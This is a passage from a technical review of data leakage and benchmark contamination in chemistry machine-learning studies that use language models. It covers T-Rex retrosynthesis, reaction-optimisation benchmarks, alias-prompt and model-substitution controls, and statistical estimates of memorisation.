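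However, other evidence suggests that the product text gives little useful information about reaction type. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to predict reaction types and passed the predictions to T-Rex. Adding product text to a classifier that already used the product's graph left T-Rex's top-1 accuracy at 56.8%. ChatGPT could also guess the reaction type wrong. For one product, it suggested an Ullmann-type coupling, but the record shows a Suzuki reaction, which uses different starting materials. If hints at reaction type explain the gain, they probably come from the candidate text, where ChatGPT has access to the reactants the network proposed.

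Later work with a stronger model suggests how much such a hint could help. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to predict reactants from the reaction's name, its position in the molecule and up to five examples. It was right for about 83% of known reactions and 25% of unknown ones. The unknown reactions may also be harder or less clearly labelled, so the name may not explain the whole gap.

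Paraphrase is a more general version of the same problem, and researchers in other fields have ways to detect it. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied written explanations that accompany answers. They trained a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, then identified the words it relied on. They chose a small model because it was likely to pick up words that give away the answer and unlikely to follow real reasoning.

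Their tests on yes-or-no questions show how much a paraphrase can reveal the answer. One kind of bad explanation stated the answer, and another turned the question and its answer into a statement. A simple measure of usefulness, with no correction for leakage, gave these explanations 0.673 and 0.505, compared with 0.121 for a genuine human explanation. After the correction, the bad explanations scored 0.038 and 0.043, and the genuine one scored 0.115.

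A chemist could adapt the idea by training a small classifier to predict the reaction type from ChatGPT's text, or to pick the true pair from the candidate text. A second classifier, given only the names in the prompt, would serve as a baseline. If the first did much better, ChatGPT's text would be adding information about the answer. This test would catch hints and favourable wording that a name search misses, but it couldn't show whether ChatGPT had memorised the reaction or inferred it.

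When a text states the answer, it also helps to know where. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well weaker models can use the partial reasoning of stronger ones. They detected where the correct answer first appeared and repeated the evaluation using only the text before that point. The new ranking of the 12 reasoning models correlated with the original at 0.84 on average, so early answers explained little of the original ranking. The same cut would work on a long ChatGPT description that names a reactant only near the end, but it would leave in any earlier hints.

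Researchers can also try to prevent hints through the prompt. In *Local-Global Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), the prompt for describing molecules forbids any reference to particular prediction tasks or biological endpoints. T-Rex's product prompt does the opposite when it asks about the final reaction. A ban is sensible, but researchers still need to read the output. The researchers who used this ban also had to reformat the generated text because language models don't always keep to a fixed structure, and a model that doesn't follow a formatting rule may not follow a ban either.

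### RetroInText and the names in the prompt

*RetroInText* (Kang, Liu and Guo, ICLR 2025) applies the idea of ChatGPT descriptions to whole multi-step synthetic routes. During training, the prompt names the product and the recorded intermediates, the molecules made along the way, and asks ChatGPT to explain how one turns into the other. Using that prompt at test time would reveal part of the answer, so Kang and colleagues switch to one that names only the product, "to ensure no information leakage".

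The precaution is necessary because ChatGPT repeats the names of intermediates in full in the sample texts. This also supports the view that T-Rex's candidate text repeats the reactants' names. But the precaution only keeps the answer out of the prompt. The test routes come from US patents, so ChatGPT could still write something from memory that points to the recorded intermediates.

Kang and colleagues do not report a mention audit, which would search the generated text for the answer. The text affects accuracy less than in T-Rex, and removing it lowers top-1 accuracy from 41.2% to 40.2%. It makes almost no difference for two-step routes (44.9% with text and 45.0% without), but adds 3.5 points for five-step routes. The wording of the prompt matters more than the presence of text, since a longer, less focused prompt lowered overall accuracy to 39.2%, below the version with no text. An audit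 would be quick to run because the test set has 5,838 products and ChatGPT is prompted to describe each in a single sentence.

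## Removing names from the text and from the prompt

A reactant's name may appear in generated text without raising the score. To test its effect, a researcher can remove the name and score the method again. This check, called identifier removal, includes both deleting names or structure strings and replacing them with neutral labels. Researchers have applied it to text written by a language model, as in T-Rex, and to the prompts given to language models, mostly in studies of reaction optimisation.

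### Deleting the reactants from T-Rex's text

Liu and colleagues deleted the reactant names that their search had found, and T-Rex's top-1 accuracy on the test set fell by 0.2%. The test set was a tenth of USPTO-50k, or about 5,000 reactions. T-Rex therefore predicted about ten fewer reactions correctly if the 0.2% means percentage points, or about five fewer if it means 0.2% of the original 52.3%.

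That is a small drop, but very few texts had a name to delete. If 3% of the test products had such a text, as in the audit, there were about 150 of them. If the deletion affected only those products and led to ten fewer correct answers, accuracy on them fell by about 7 points, so the names may have helped quite a lot where they appeared. This hardly matters for T-Rex's overall score, but it would matter a great deal for a newer model that names reactants more often.

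Liu and colleagues give no interval for the 0.2%, and the accuracies alone are not enough to work one out. What's missing is how many individual predictions changed. Let $b$ be the number of reactions that T-Rex got right before the deletion and wrong after it, and $c$ the number that went the other way. With $n$ test reactions, the fall in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

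If ten reactions got worse and none got better, chance is an unlikely explanation (a sign test gives $p \approx 0.002$). If 20 got worse and ten got better, the net loss is still ten, but the interval runs from a loss of 21 reactions to a gain of one.

The meaning of the result also depends on whether they retrained the network after deleting the names, which the paper doesn't say. If they didn't, the network learned from text with names and was tested on text without them. A small fall in performance would then mean that the network made little use of the names, although part of any fall could come from the unfamiliar gaps in the text. If they did retrain it, the network could learn to use other hints instead, such as the reaction type, and the fall would measure only what the names add to the rest of the text.

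Retraining also adds noise, because two training runs rarely give identical predictions. Suppose the retrained model did worse on 250 reactions and better on 240. The net loss is again ten, but the interval now extends about 43 reactions either side, or nearly 0.9 points. A drop of 0.2 points would then be almost no evidence that removing the names had an effect, and the researchers would need several training runs with and without the names.

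If the test covered only the product text, as the audit probably did, it could not have found much, because most of T-Rex's gain comes from the candidate text.

Simple deletion wouldn't work well on the candidate text either, because that text names both true and false pairs. A better test would replace the names with "reactant A" and "reactant B" throughout and retrain the re-ranker several times. If the re-ranker could still pick out the true pair, the names would not be the whole explanation, and ChatGPT's descriptions would contain useful information. Some of that information would be ordinary chemistry, such as a remark that one reactant contains a bromine atom. As a control, the researchers could delete the same number of unrelated chemical names to see how much the editing alone hurts performance.

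### Language models that choose the next experiment

In reaction optimisation, the names are in the prompt. A chemist wants the combination of ligand, base, solvent and other conditions that gives the highest yield, but can run only a few dozen experiments. The usual automated method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next experiment. Researchers can compare methods without a laboratory by using datasets in which chemists have already measured all or nearly all combinations, and looking up the yield of each combination a method picks.

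A language model can do the same task. It receives the list of options and the results so far, and replies with the next experiment. Unlike a standard Bayesian optimiser, it may have learned from its training data which ligands usually suit a palladium-catalysed reaction. That data may also include the paper that the lookup table came from.

MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI this way in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*. They used six published datasets with between 648 and 5,684 measurements, and ran 20 campaigns per model on each. On the five datasets with a single objective, the best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation. Their advantage was largest where good conditions were rare, and the researchers attribute it to pre-trained chemical knowledge.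 One dataset, which measures conversion in Suzuki couplings, is little help in comparing the methods, because random guessing also found near-perfect conditions.

The paper raises the possibility of memorisation but reports no direct test for it. The researchers didn't rerun the campaigns without reagent names or ask the models to recite published yields. Instead, they rely on the amide-coupling dataset, which they consider "unlikely to appear in training corpora" because it is recent. The models also did well on that dataset.

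This argument is weak. The dataset's preprint has a 2024 identifier and several of the models came out in 2025, so the timing doesn't rule out exposure. Amide coupling is also among the best-studied reactions in medicinal chemistry, as MacKnight and colleagues point out, so a model could do well on the dataset from general knowledge. Even if general knowledge explains that result, it may not explain results on the Buchwald–Hartwig and Suzuki yield datasets, both published in 2018.

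Another experiment by MacKnight and colleagues suggests how leakage could affect results. The models were less consistent on a Chan–Lam coupling dataset from 2025, which covers little-studied chemistry and has two competing objectives. When the researchers put the full source paper in the prompt, several models improved substantially, and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat Bayesian optimisation even under the strictest way of scoring repeated measurements. The researchers present this as a way to supply missing domain knowledge, which is reasonable for a chemist planning new experiments. But in a benchmark, a model trained on the paper might get a similar advantage without the paper appearing in the prompt.

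### Three versions of one prompt

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets. Two cover palladium-catalysed reactions, two cover protein variants, and the others cover self-assembling tripeptides, molecules for organic solar cells and mixed-metal catalysts. Each campaign had ten rounds of three, five or ten experiments, and the researchers repeated every condition with 15 random seeds.

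They wrote three versions of each prompt. For the direct arylation of imidazoles, one of the two palladium reactions, the versions differ as follows.

| Prompt | The task | A ligand in the list | A solvent in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Direct C–H arylation of an imidazole | X-Phos: very bulky, electron-rich | p-Xylene: aromatic hydrocarbon, boils at 138 °C |
| Alias | Cross-coupling of an aryl halide with a heterocyclic nucleophile | ligand1: very bulky, electron-rich | solvent2: aromatic hydrocarbon, boils at 138 °C |
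| Blind | Maximise an unknown function | An unrelated word, such as a make of car | An unrelated word, such as a kind of tree |

The default prompt lets a model use everything it knows, including any published results it has memorised. The alias prompt is meant to block recall of particular compounds while leaving enough chemistry to reason with. With the blind prompt, a model can learn only from the campaign's results. The researchers shuffled the labels and the order of the options between seeds so that a model couldn't gain by favouring a fixed position in the list.

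To compare datasets of different difficulty, they measured the area under a curve (AUC). The curve tracks either the best result found so far or the share of the top 2% of candidates found so far, so a method gets more credit for finding good candidates early. They then rescaled the area:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{best}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}.$$

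Random selection scores 0 and the best statistical method for that dataset scores 1. A language model that beats the statistical method scores above 1.

Default and alias prompts often gave similar scores. From this, Akke and colleagues infer that the models mostly used the chemical descriptors in the prompt and did not draw on memorised associations with the names. Performance was slightly better when the prompt contained more information (rank correlation 0.20, one-sided $p = 0.03$). Compared with the blind prompt, the prior information was worth about one batch of experiments, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches. A campaign has ten batches, so the interval runs from slightly below zero to about a quarter of a campaign.

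These models also did less well against statistical methods than the models MacKnight and colleagues tested. With the default prompt, they beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and the tripeptides, but no setup matched it on average. The two studies used different models, datasets and batch sizes, and Akke and colleagues took most of their statistical methods from papers that had tuned them to the same datasets. The disagreement is therefore not evidence that leakage inflated the earlier results.

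### The dataset that the models knew

Akke and colleagues initially included an eighth dataset, on hybrid perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells. Its 192 candidates each combine one of 16 organic ions, one of four halides and one of three metals. They ran ten seeds and then dropped the dataset from the main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it.

According to the paper's supplement, every model given the default prompt consistently proposed one of the three best candidates in its first batch, before it had received any results. A random batch of three would include one of them only about 5% of the time. With the alias prompt, the models stopped doing this completely and began to reason in general terms. The researchers treat the case as a positive control because it shows that comparing default and alias prompts can expose memorisation.

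This control is useful but imperfect. The supplement describes the pattern without giving counts for each model. The alias prompt left out the explicit description of the target as well as the reagent names. The perovskite literature is also large, so a model might know which combinations are promising without having read this table. Recall of specific results is a good explanation for such consistent success in the first batch, but the experiment can't show whether those results came from the benchmark or from other papers on the same materials.

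Dropping the perovskite dataset, on which the default and alias prompts clearly differed, also limits the main result. The similar default and alias scores come from seven datasets on which the models "did not appear to know the actual optimal candidates". The researchers also chose their two palladium reactions over the Suzuki reaction partly because the models seemed to know the Suzuki reaction well. Their averages therefore cover datasets that had already passed an informal check for memorisation, and provide little evidence about the two Suzuki datasets in the earlier benchmark by MacKnight and colleagues.

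The first batch deserves separate attention. Akke and colleagues used a second language model to estimate which options the tested model favoured at each step, based on its written reasoning. These preferences changed about three times as much after the first results as after later ones. A memorised answer should therefore show up most clearly in the opening choices, and a score averaged over ten batches can hide it.

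### When a name makes the score worse

On direct arylation, GPT-5.4 did worse with names than without them. The best of the 12 ligands is CgMe-PPh, an obscure phosphine. GPT-5.4 chose it in 48.5% of its selections with the blind prompt, 22.3% with the alias prompt and 5.6% with the default prompt. Picking ligands at random would give 8.3%.

When it could see the names, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos in 63.3% of its selections, compared with 12.3% under the blind prompt. X-Phos is the best-known ligand for this general class of reactions. A Google Scholar search for it together with palladium returns 2,600 results, compared with 13 for the ligand CgMe-PPh. X-Phos appears 435 times in two open collections of training text, RedPajama and C4, and CgMe-PPh never does. GPT-5.4 sometimes described CgMe-PPh as promising to explore but then didn't try it. Qwen3.5 had a milder form of the same bias, which wasn't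 significant in the other three models.

This is evidence against leakage, because a model that had memorised the published results would have chosen CgMe-PPh immediately. GPT-5.4 instead followed a general rule from the literature that fails on this dataset.

A protein's name had a similar but smaller effect. One of the protein datasets covers TrpB, an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. When the prompt identified the enzyme, tryptophan's share of the models' first proposals rose from 4.8% to 6.5%, though it makes up only 0.2% of the residues in the best 1% of variants. The models often justified choosing tryptophan with plausible biochemistry, saying that aromatic residues would stack against the enzyme's substrate. Over the whole campaign, as results came in, the effect was no longer significant.

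The difference between the default and alias scores therefore mixes several effects. It helps to write the total value of the prior information as two steps:

$$S_{\text{default}} - S_{\text{blind}} = (S_{\text{default}} - S_{\text{alias}}) + (S_{\text{alias}} - S_{\text{blind}}).$$

The last bracket roughly measures the model's gain from chemical descriptors. The bracket before it measures the net gain from names, which combines the effects of memorised results, legitimate knowledge and misleading habits such as the preference for X-Phos. If memorised results raise the score by as much as bad habits lower it, the default and alias scores will match despite the leakage. Checking individual choices, as Akke and colleagues did with the ligands, can reveal this.

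### What an alias leaves in the prompt

An alias hides a compound only if the remaining descriptors don't identify it. In the direct arylation prompt, "base1" is an acetate with a potassium ion, which can only be potassium acetate. Another entry is a phosphine with "standard aryl" groups and a $pK_a$ of 2.73, which a chemist would recognise as triphenylphosphine. The alias prompt for the second palladium reaction, an aryl amination, replaces the names of the aryl halides but includes their SMILES strings in the next column. Akke and colleagues say that models rarely reconstructed the compounds, but the models could have done so.

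The experimental settings can identify a dataset too. The alias prompt for direct arylation keeps the original temperatures of 90, 105 and 120 °C and the concentrations of 0.057, 0.1 and 0.153. A model that had memorised the source paper might recognise that unusual set of numbers even with every reagent hidden.

Akke and colleagues kept the amino acids' names in the alias prompts, because there are only 20 common amino acids and almost any useful descriptor would identify each one. On the protein datasets, the alias prompt can therefore hide only the context, such as the enzyme's name. The tripeptide dataset is one of the two on which the language models beat the best statistical method, but the alias prompt can't be used to test whether the models had memorised particular tripeptide sequences.

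Researchers can disguise a benchmark further by rewriting SMILES strings or transforming target values. But the more they hide, the less chemical information the model has to work with, which makes a lower score harder to interpret.

### Knowledge that depends on the name

The perovskite result is puzzling because the suspicious first choices disappeared under the alias prompt, even though that prompt may still have identified the elements. The default prompt lists atomic masses, including 126.90 for iodine and 207.20 for lead, and according to the supplement, the alias prompt kept the chemical descriptors. If those included the masses, any model could have worked out the elements, so hiding the names apparently stopped the recall without making the materials anonymous.

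*Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation, using a benchmark called ChemIDBench. Saadi and Wang asked the same questions about each of 896 approved drugs, identifying it by its common name, its IUPAC name and its SMILES string. They tested seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, two of them specialised in chemistry.

The models correctly said what a drug treats for 22.5% to 43.5% of drugs when the prompt gave the common name, 0.9% to 3.7% when it gave the SMILES string, and 0.1% to 9.5% when it gave the IUPAC name. But every model did better with SMILES than with the common name, by 13 to 28 points, when asked whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, which a model can answer from the structure, so SMILES strings are not simply harder for the models to read.

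Failure to recognise the molecule doesn't fully explain the drop either. One of the chemistry models, ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, could write the correct common name of 62 drugs from their SMILES. It correctly stated what 40.3% of those drugs treat when given their names, but only 3.2% when given their SMILES. In six of the models, adding the common name next to the SMILES string recovered at least 91.8% of the lost accuracy. Saadi and Wang also copied the internal activity that a drug's name produces into a run with only its SMILES. The model could then retrieve the missing fact, which it had stored but couldn't retrieve from the SMILES alone. Activity copied from a different drug didn't help.

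A model that fails to recall a memorised value when the names are removed may still recall it when given the right name. Many benchmark files also store values next to SMILES strings, and a model that learned them in that form might recall them just as well without the names. A thorough check should therefore test each identifier alone and in combination.

The same finding matters for T-Rex, whose prompts used IUPAC names. If ChatGPT's knowledge were organised like that of these seven models, an IUPAC name would have been a poor way to elicit facts that the literature reports under a common name. Reaction details might be easier to elicit, though, because patents often use systematic names for new compounds. Nobody has tested this for the 2023 ChatGPT model, and Saadi and Wang's results come from fairly small models that may connect names and structures less well than current commercial models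 do.

When their benchmark paired the SMILES of one drug with the name of another, the models mostly relied on the wrong name to answer questions about identity and use, and on the SMILES to answer questions about structure. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B identified the molecule as the drug named in the prompt 85.5% of the time. A researcher who wants to hide a name should therefore replace it with a neutral label, because another real name would bring in knowledge about the wrong molecule.

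### Keeping the names and using newer reactions

Sometimes the names are the only chemical information that distinguishes the options in a question. *RxnOptBench* (2026), a benchmark built from tables of tested reaction conditions, includes a palladium-catalysed reaction with four possible ligands: BINAP, DPPF, Dpephos and triphenylphosphine. Their yields were 35%, 21%, 96% and 0% respectively. Five of the 12 tested models, including all three proprietary ones, picked Dpephos. If the options read "ligand 1" to "ligand 4", with no descriptors, even an expert could only guess. Accuracy would fall to chance whether or not the models had memorised the answer, so the fall would not be evidence of memorisation.

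The benchmark therefore keeps the names and relies on recent publications. Its 4,773 questions come from 552 tables in 232 papers published in 2025. Some questions also have two versions, which differ only in that one includes two to five results from the same table, never the best one. Since the model has the same stored knowledge for both versions, a better score with the extra results suggests that it is learning from them. The improvement could also come from memory, though, because a few rows from a table might help a model recognise the paper.

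Nor does a 2025 publication date guarantee that the questions are new to models released in 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The paper itself acknowledges that recency "reduces but does not eliminate exact source exposure". The scores do limit how much recall there can have been. When the task was to choose the best complete set of conditions without any extra results, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 36.8%, against 17.8% for random guessing. Suppose it had memorised the answers to a share $r$ of the questions and did no better than chance on the rest. Then

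$$0.178 + 0.822\,r = 0.368,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.23$. If it did better than chance on the rest, the memorised share must be smaller still.

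## Replacing the commercial model with another one

Removing names only tests for leakage that depends on names. A broader check replaces the whole commercial model with one that is less likely to have seen the answers. If the gain stays about the same, leakage becomes a weaker explanation for it. The substitute $g$ takes the place of $f_{-T}$, the model trained without the test items, which nobody outside the company can build. The estimate of leakage is then

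$$\hat{L} = G(f) - G(g).$$

This estimate is correct only if $g$ improves the score by as much as $f_{-T}$ would have. It is too high if $g$ is worse at chemistry than $f_{-T}$, because part of the difference is then due to skill, and too low if $g$ was also trained on the answers.

### The MolT5 swap in T-Rex

Liu and colleagues replaced the ChatGPT text in T-Rex with text from MolT5, a much more specialised model. Edwards, Lai and colleagues built MolT5 to turn a SMILES string into a short description (*Translation between Molecules and Natural Language*, 2022). The results on USPTO-50k were as follows.

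| Text given to the re-ranker | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| MolT5 | 50.9% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| ChatGPT | 52.3% | 73.5% | 78.5% |

Replacing ChatGPT with MolT5 preserved 5.6 of the 7.0 points that ChatGPT's text adds to top-1 accuracy, so the estimate of leakage is 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues call the MolT5 version "substantially worse" and take this as evidence that text quality matters, but they also cite the swap as evidence against leakage. A smaller gap between the two models would strengthen the evidence against leakage but weaken the evidence that text quality matters.

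Liu and colleagues also report that none of MolT5's texts mentioned a reactant. That is weak evidence, because MolT5 learned to write descriptions that leave names out. Edwards and colleagues fine-tuned it on a dataset of 33,010 molecules with descriptions, after replacing the name at the start of each description with "The molecule is".

MolT5 normally describes one molecule at a time, so its descriptions can't favour a pair of reactants memorised from a patent, as ChatGPT's might. Probably none of MolT5's 5.6 points come from memorised pairs.

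The swap appears among the tests of the re-ranking stage, so ChatGPT probably still wrote the product text used to find the candidates. Any leakage in that text would raise both scores, so comparing them would not reveal it. This gap is minor because the product text seems to account for fewer than 2 points of T-Rex's 8.6-point lead over G2Gs.

### What the re-ranker could learn from wrong descriptions

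The paper prints three MolT5 texts, and all are badly wrong. MolT5 described 3-bromo-4-phenylmethoxyphenol as a cyclic ketone, a spiro compound and a mouse metabolite derived from cyclopropane. It called another product an epoxide and an anti-ulcer drug, and used the invented words "nipecoside" and "cinchoyl". If the re-ranker gets 80% of ChatGPT's gain from text like this, most of that gain can't depend on correct chemistry.

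Parts of the MolT5 texts are correct, such as the mention of fluorine and an amide group in the third product. Liu and colleagues reject "tertiary amino compound" for the second product, but the term fits because one of the product's ring nitrogens is bonded to three carbon groups. The printed texts all describe products, and MolT5 may do better on reactants, which are often smaller and simpler.

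Even a false description can carry information about a molecule's structure. If MolT5 tends to write "cyclic ketone" for molecules with a certain fragment, the re-ranker can learn to treat the phrase as a code for that fragment. The text would then be a second, noisy encoding of the molecule, shaped by the 100 million SMILES strings in MolT5's training data. A gain from this encoding would be legitimate, but it wouldn't show that the re-ranker benefits from chemical explanations.

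The version without text is also a weak baseline. The re-ranker receives graphs of the candidate reactants but not of the product, which ChatGPT's text names. Without the text, it has to score the reactants with no input that identifies the intended product. Part of the 7.0 points may therefore come from naming the product rather than from the quality of the writing.

The other reason is a term in the training objective that compares the numerical summaries of different texts. A version with no text presumably could not use this term. When Liu and colleagues kept ChatGPT's text and dropped only the term, top-1 accuracy was 49.1%. On that basis, the text adds 3.8 points and the term another 3.2. They don't report MolT5 without the term, so it isn't known how much of its 5.6-point gain comes from the text.

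The top-3 scores also suggest that the baseline, the re-ranker without text, is poor. The true reactants were among the top three candidates for 70.5% of products before re-ranking and for 63.3% after it.

### Shuffling the descriptions

The missing control is to retrain the re-ranker with each molecule paired with another molecule's description. This keeps the vocabulary, length and style the same but breaks the link between text and structure. If accuracy stayed near 50.9% with shuffled MolT5 text, the content of the descriptions would be irrelevant. If it fell to about 45%, the re-ranker would be using something in the text that depends on the molecule. *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning* argues generally for such controls because learning algorithms readily exploit experimental artefacts instead of relevant patterns.

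Such a control can find that random text helps as much as a language model's text, as happened in image classification. The classifier CLIP matches a picture to phrases such as "a photo of a waffle", and earlier researchers had improved it by adding details from GPT-3, such as "a round shape". *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced those details with random words and characters. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 57.34% with no descriptions, 58.56% with GPT-3's and 58.57% with the random text. It was 58.16% when every class was given the same random selection of GPT-3 descriptions.

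Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over many versions of each phrase. T-Rex doesn't average in this way, so its result may have a different explanation. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions also scored higher than the random strings, by 0.2 and 0.6 points. But readers of the earlier work could easily have credited GPT-3's knowledge for a gain that random text could mostly reproduce.

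However, *RAG-Enhanced Collaborative LLM Agents for Drug Discovery* (2025) added generated descriptions to molecules' SMILES strings on four property benchmarks and found that some descriptions lowered performance compared with the SMILES alone. This makes it less likely that just any text would have improved T-Rex, although in that study the network's input always identified the molecule.

A shuffle for T-Rex would need some care:

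- Each molecule could keep the same wrong description throughout, or get a new one every time it appears. With a fixed description, the network can still learn that a certain text means benzyl bromide, which turns up in many reactions. Comparing the two versions would show how much of the gain comes from the text acting as a label.
- ChatGPT's descriptions repeat the molecules' names, so a plain shuffle would also attach the wrong names. The researcher should put the correct names back and shuffle only the rest.
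- True and false pairs must draw on the same pool of descriptions. Otherwise the origin of a text could reveal which pair is correct.

### The remaining 1.4 points

ChatGPT's lead over MolT5 could come from better text, as Liu and colleagues believe. Its descriptions contain serious errors, but they are less wrong than MolT5's and usually identify the main groups in the molecule. The lead could also come from leakage, since ChatGPT may have read the patents and could connect the molecules in its prompt. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

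A third possible explanation, chance in the choice of test reactions, is unlikely. The standard USPTO-50k test set has 5,007 reactions, according to *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026), so 1.4 points is about 70 reactions. By the formula for paired predictions in the previous section, a net difference of 70 is distinguishable from zero if the two versions differ on fewer than about 1,275 reactions, or a quarter of the test set. They probably differ on fewer than that, because even two re-rankers that chose independently, each with the published success rates, would differ on only about 23%.

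Variation between training runs is harder to rule out as the cause of the difference. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, whereas the results for *ConRetroBert*, a specialised retrosynthesis model, are averages over three. Small changes to T-Rex also move its score by as much as the difference in question. The full system uses two networks to convert ChatGPT's text into numbers. Top-1 accuracy was 50.9% with only PubMedBERT, the same as the MolT5 result, and 50.2% with only the other network. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the MolT5 version used both networks. If it used only one, MolT5's text did as well as ChatGPT's.

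MolT5 may also be affected by leakage. Its training text was C4, a filtered copy of the web from April 2019, and the USPTO reactions come from patents granted between 1976 and 2016. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that patents.google.com contributes more text to C4 than any other website, and that most of those patents come from the US patent office. C4's filters keep only lines that have at least three words and end in punctuation, which would remove most tables of structures but keep a paragraph describing how a chemist made a compound.

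The amount is small, less than 0.05% of the corpus according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), but C4 has about 156 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so it could still be up to 78 million tokens. This text would also be hard for MolT5 to use, because the patents identify molecules mainly by name and MolT5 receives SMILES. Its other training set, the 100 million SMILES strings, contains single molecules, not reactions, and nothing in that stage of training explicitly links the strings to the text. MolT5 is therefore much less likely than ChatGPT to have recalled a test reaction, though nobody has searched C4 for the test patents.

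### Comparing the gap on seen and unseen items

A better comparison uses a second set of test items that neither model can have seen. Let $S$ be the possibly seen items, $U$ the unseen ones, and $A_f(S)$ the accuracy of the method on $S$ when it uses model $f$. The quantity of interest is how much larger the commercial model's lead is on the seen items:

$$D = [A_f(S) - A_g(S)] - [A_f(U) - A_g(U)].$$

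Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Possibly seen reactions | Unseen reactions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Substitute | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| Gap | 6 points | 2 points | $D$ = 4 points |

The commercial model's score fell by 10 points from the old reactions to the unseen ones. The substitute's score fell by 6, which suggests that the unseen reactions are harder, so testing only the commercial model could overstate the effect of leakage. Comparing the models only on the old reactions could also overstate it, because the commercial model leads by 6 points there and still leads by 2 on the unseen reactions, where neither model has seen the answers. Comparing both models on both sets leaves 4 points that leakage could explain.

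To see what this assumes, let $L_f$ and $L_g$ be the points that each model gains on $S$ from leakage, and let $q_S$ and $q_U$ be the gaps that would exist on each set without any. Then

$$D = (L_f - L_g) + (q_S - q_U).$$

$D$ equals the commercial model's leakage only if the substitute has none and the skill gap is the same on both sets. A stable gap is easiest to justify if the two sets are equally difficult. A difference in difficulty does no harm if it lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, but it often lowers them unequally. If the new reactions are so hard that both models score near zero, the gap will close even without leakage.

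T-Rex's lead over G2Gs ranged from 3.3 to 12.1 points, depending on which of the two datasets Liu and colleagues used for training and for testing. All these reactions come from old US patents that could have been in ChatGPT's training data, so the variation of almost 9 points probably has little to do with what ChatGPT was trained on. A $D$ of 4 points would therefore be hard to interpret.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) use many substitute models to account for differences in difficulty between two benchmarks. They call equal difficulty "a very strong assumption that is rarely true". Their method runs 20 reference models on both the original benchmark and a similar new one, then fits a curve that predicts the original score from the new one. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark and 72% on the original. The curve predicts only 37% on the original,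 so the estimated effect is 35 points. Subtracting the model's two scores would give 12.

In a test with deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 98% of the models whose performance didn't carry over to new items of the same kind, while the best older method detected 71%. The reference models may also have seen the benchmark, but Dekoninck and colleagues note that this makes the test more cautious because it raises the expected score. For T-Rex, a researcher would need to generate text with every reference model and retrain the network for each one, which is expensive but possible.

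Forecasting researchers have used simpler versions, since questions about events after a model's training cutoff are easy to find. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the gap between commercial models and locally run ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions whose answers no model could have seen, as one would expect if the commercial models had benefited more from leakage. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares models' readings of company earnings calls, the apparent effect of DeepSeek's cutoff shrank to 0.020 once the researchers subtracted the trend shared by all the models, compared with an average deviation of 0.46. They argue that even this remaining effect wasn't due to leakage.

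Without a second model, the result can be impossible to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's success rate was 74.4% on the earlier period and 72.8% on the later one, with an interval for the difference of −5.3 to 8.5 percentage points. According to the paper, even this interval can't put a limit on leakage, because the topics in the two periods may differ in difficulty.

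The comparison also needs a lot of data. If two models differ on a share $d$ of the items in each set, the approximate 95% interval for $D$ is

$$D \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n_S} + \frac{d}{n_U}}.$$

Suppose T-Rex with ChatGPT and T-Rex with MolT5 differ on 15% of reactions. With 5,007 old reactions and 500 new ones, the interval extends 3.6 points on either side. Even with unlimited new reactions it would extend 1.1 points, so an effect of 1.4 points would be barely detectable. The test can rule out leakage as the explanation for most of T-Rex's 7.0 points, but it is unlikely to show what caused the last 1.4.

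### Choosing a substitute

Researchers can search the training data of a model with an open corpus, such as OLMo 2, for the test items. But such a model may be weaker at chemistry than a leading commercial model, and the gap on seen items would then include a difference in skill. Another commercial model would be closer in skill, but its training data are also secret and may include the same test items.

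Researchers can also control the training data themselves. For the language model *RetroDFM-R*, they removed every reaction whose product appears in the USPTO test sets, then checked all ten parts of the training corpus for leaks. This is close to $f_{-T}$ for the data they added, but it does not remove anything a general-purpose starting model had already learned from patents.

An earlier version of the same commercial model could be a good replacement because it probably behaves similarly and has similar strengths. But it helps only if its training ended before the benchmark appeared, and USPTO-50k and ESOL are older than any capable chat model. A few research models have deliberately limited training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses two of them, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, as controls in a study of economic forecasting, and reports the smallest effect that its test could detect.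 Chemists could start reporting the smallest detectable effect straight away, but a similar control for ESOL would need a model trained only on text from before 2004, which would have learned much less chemistry than a current one.

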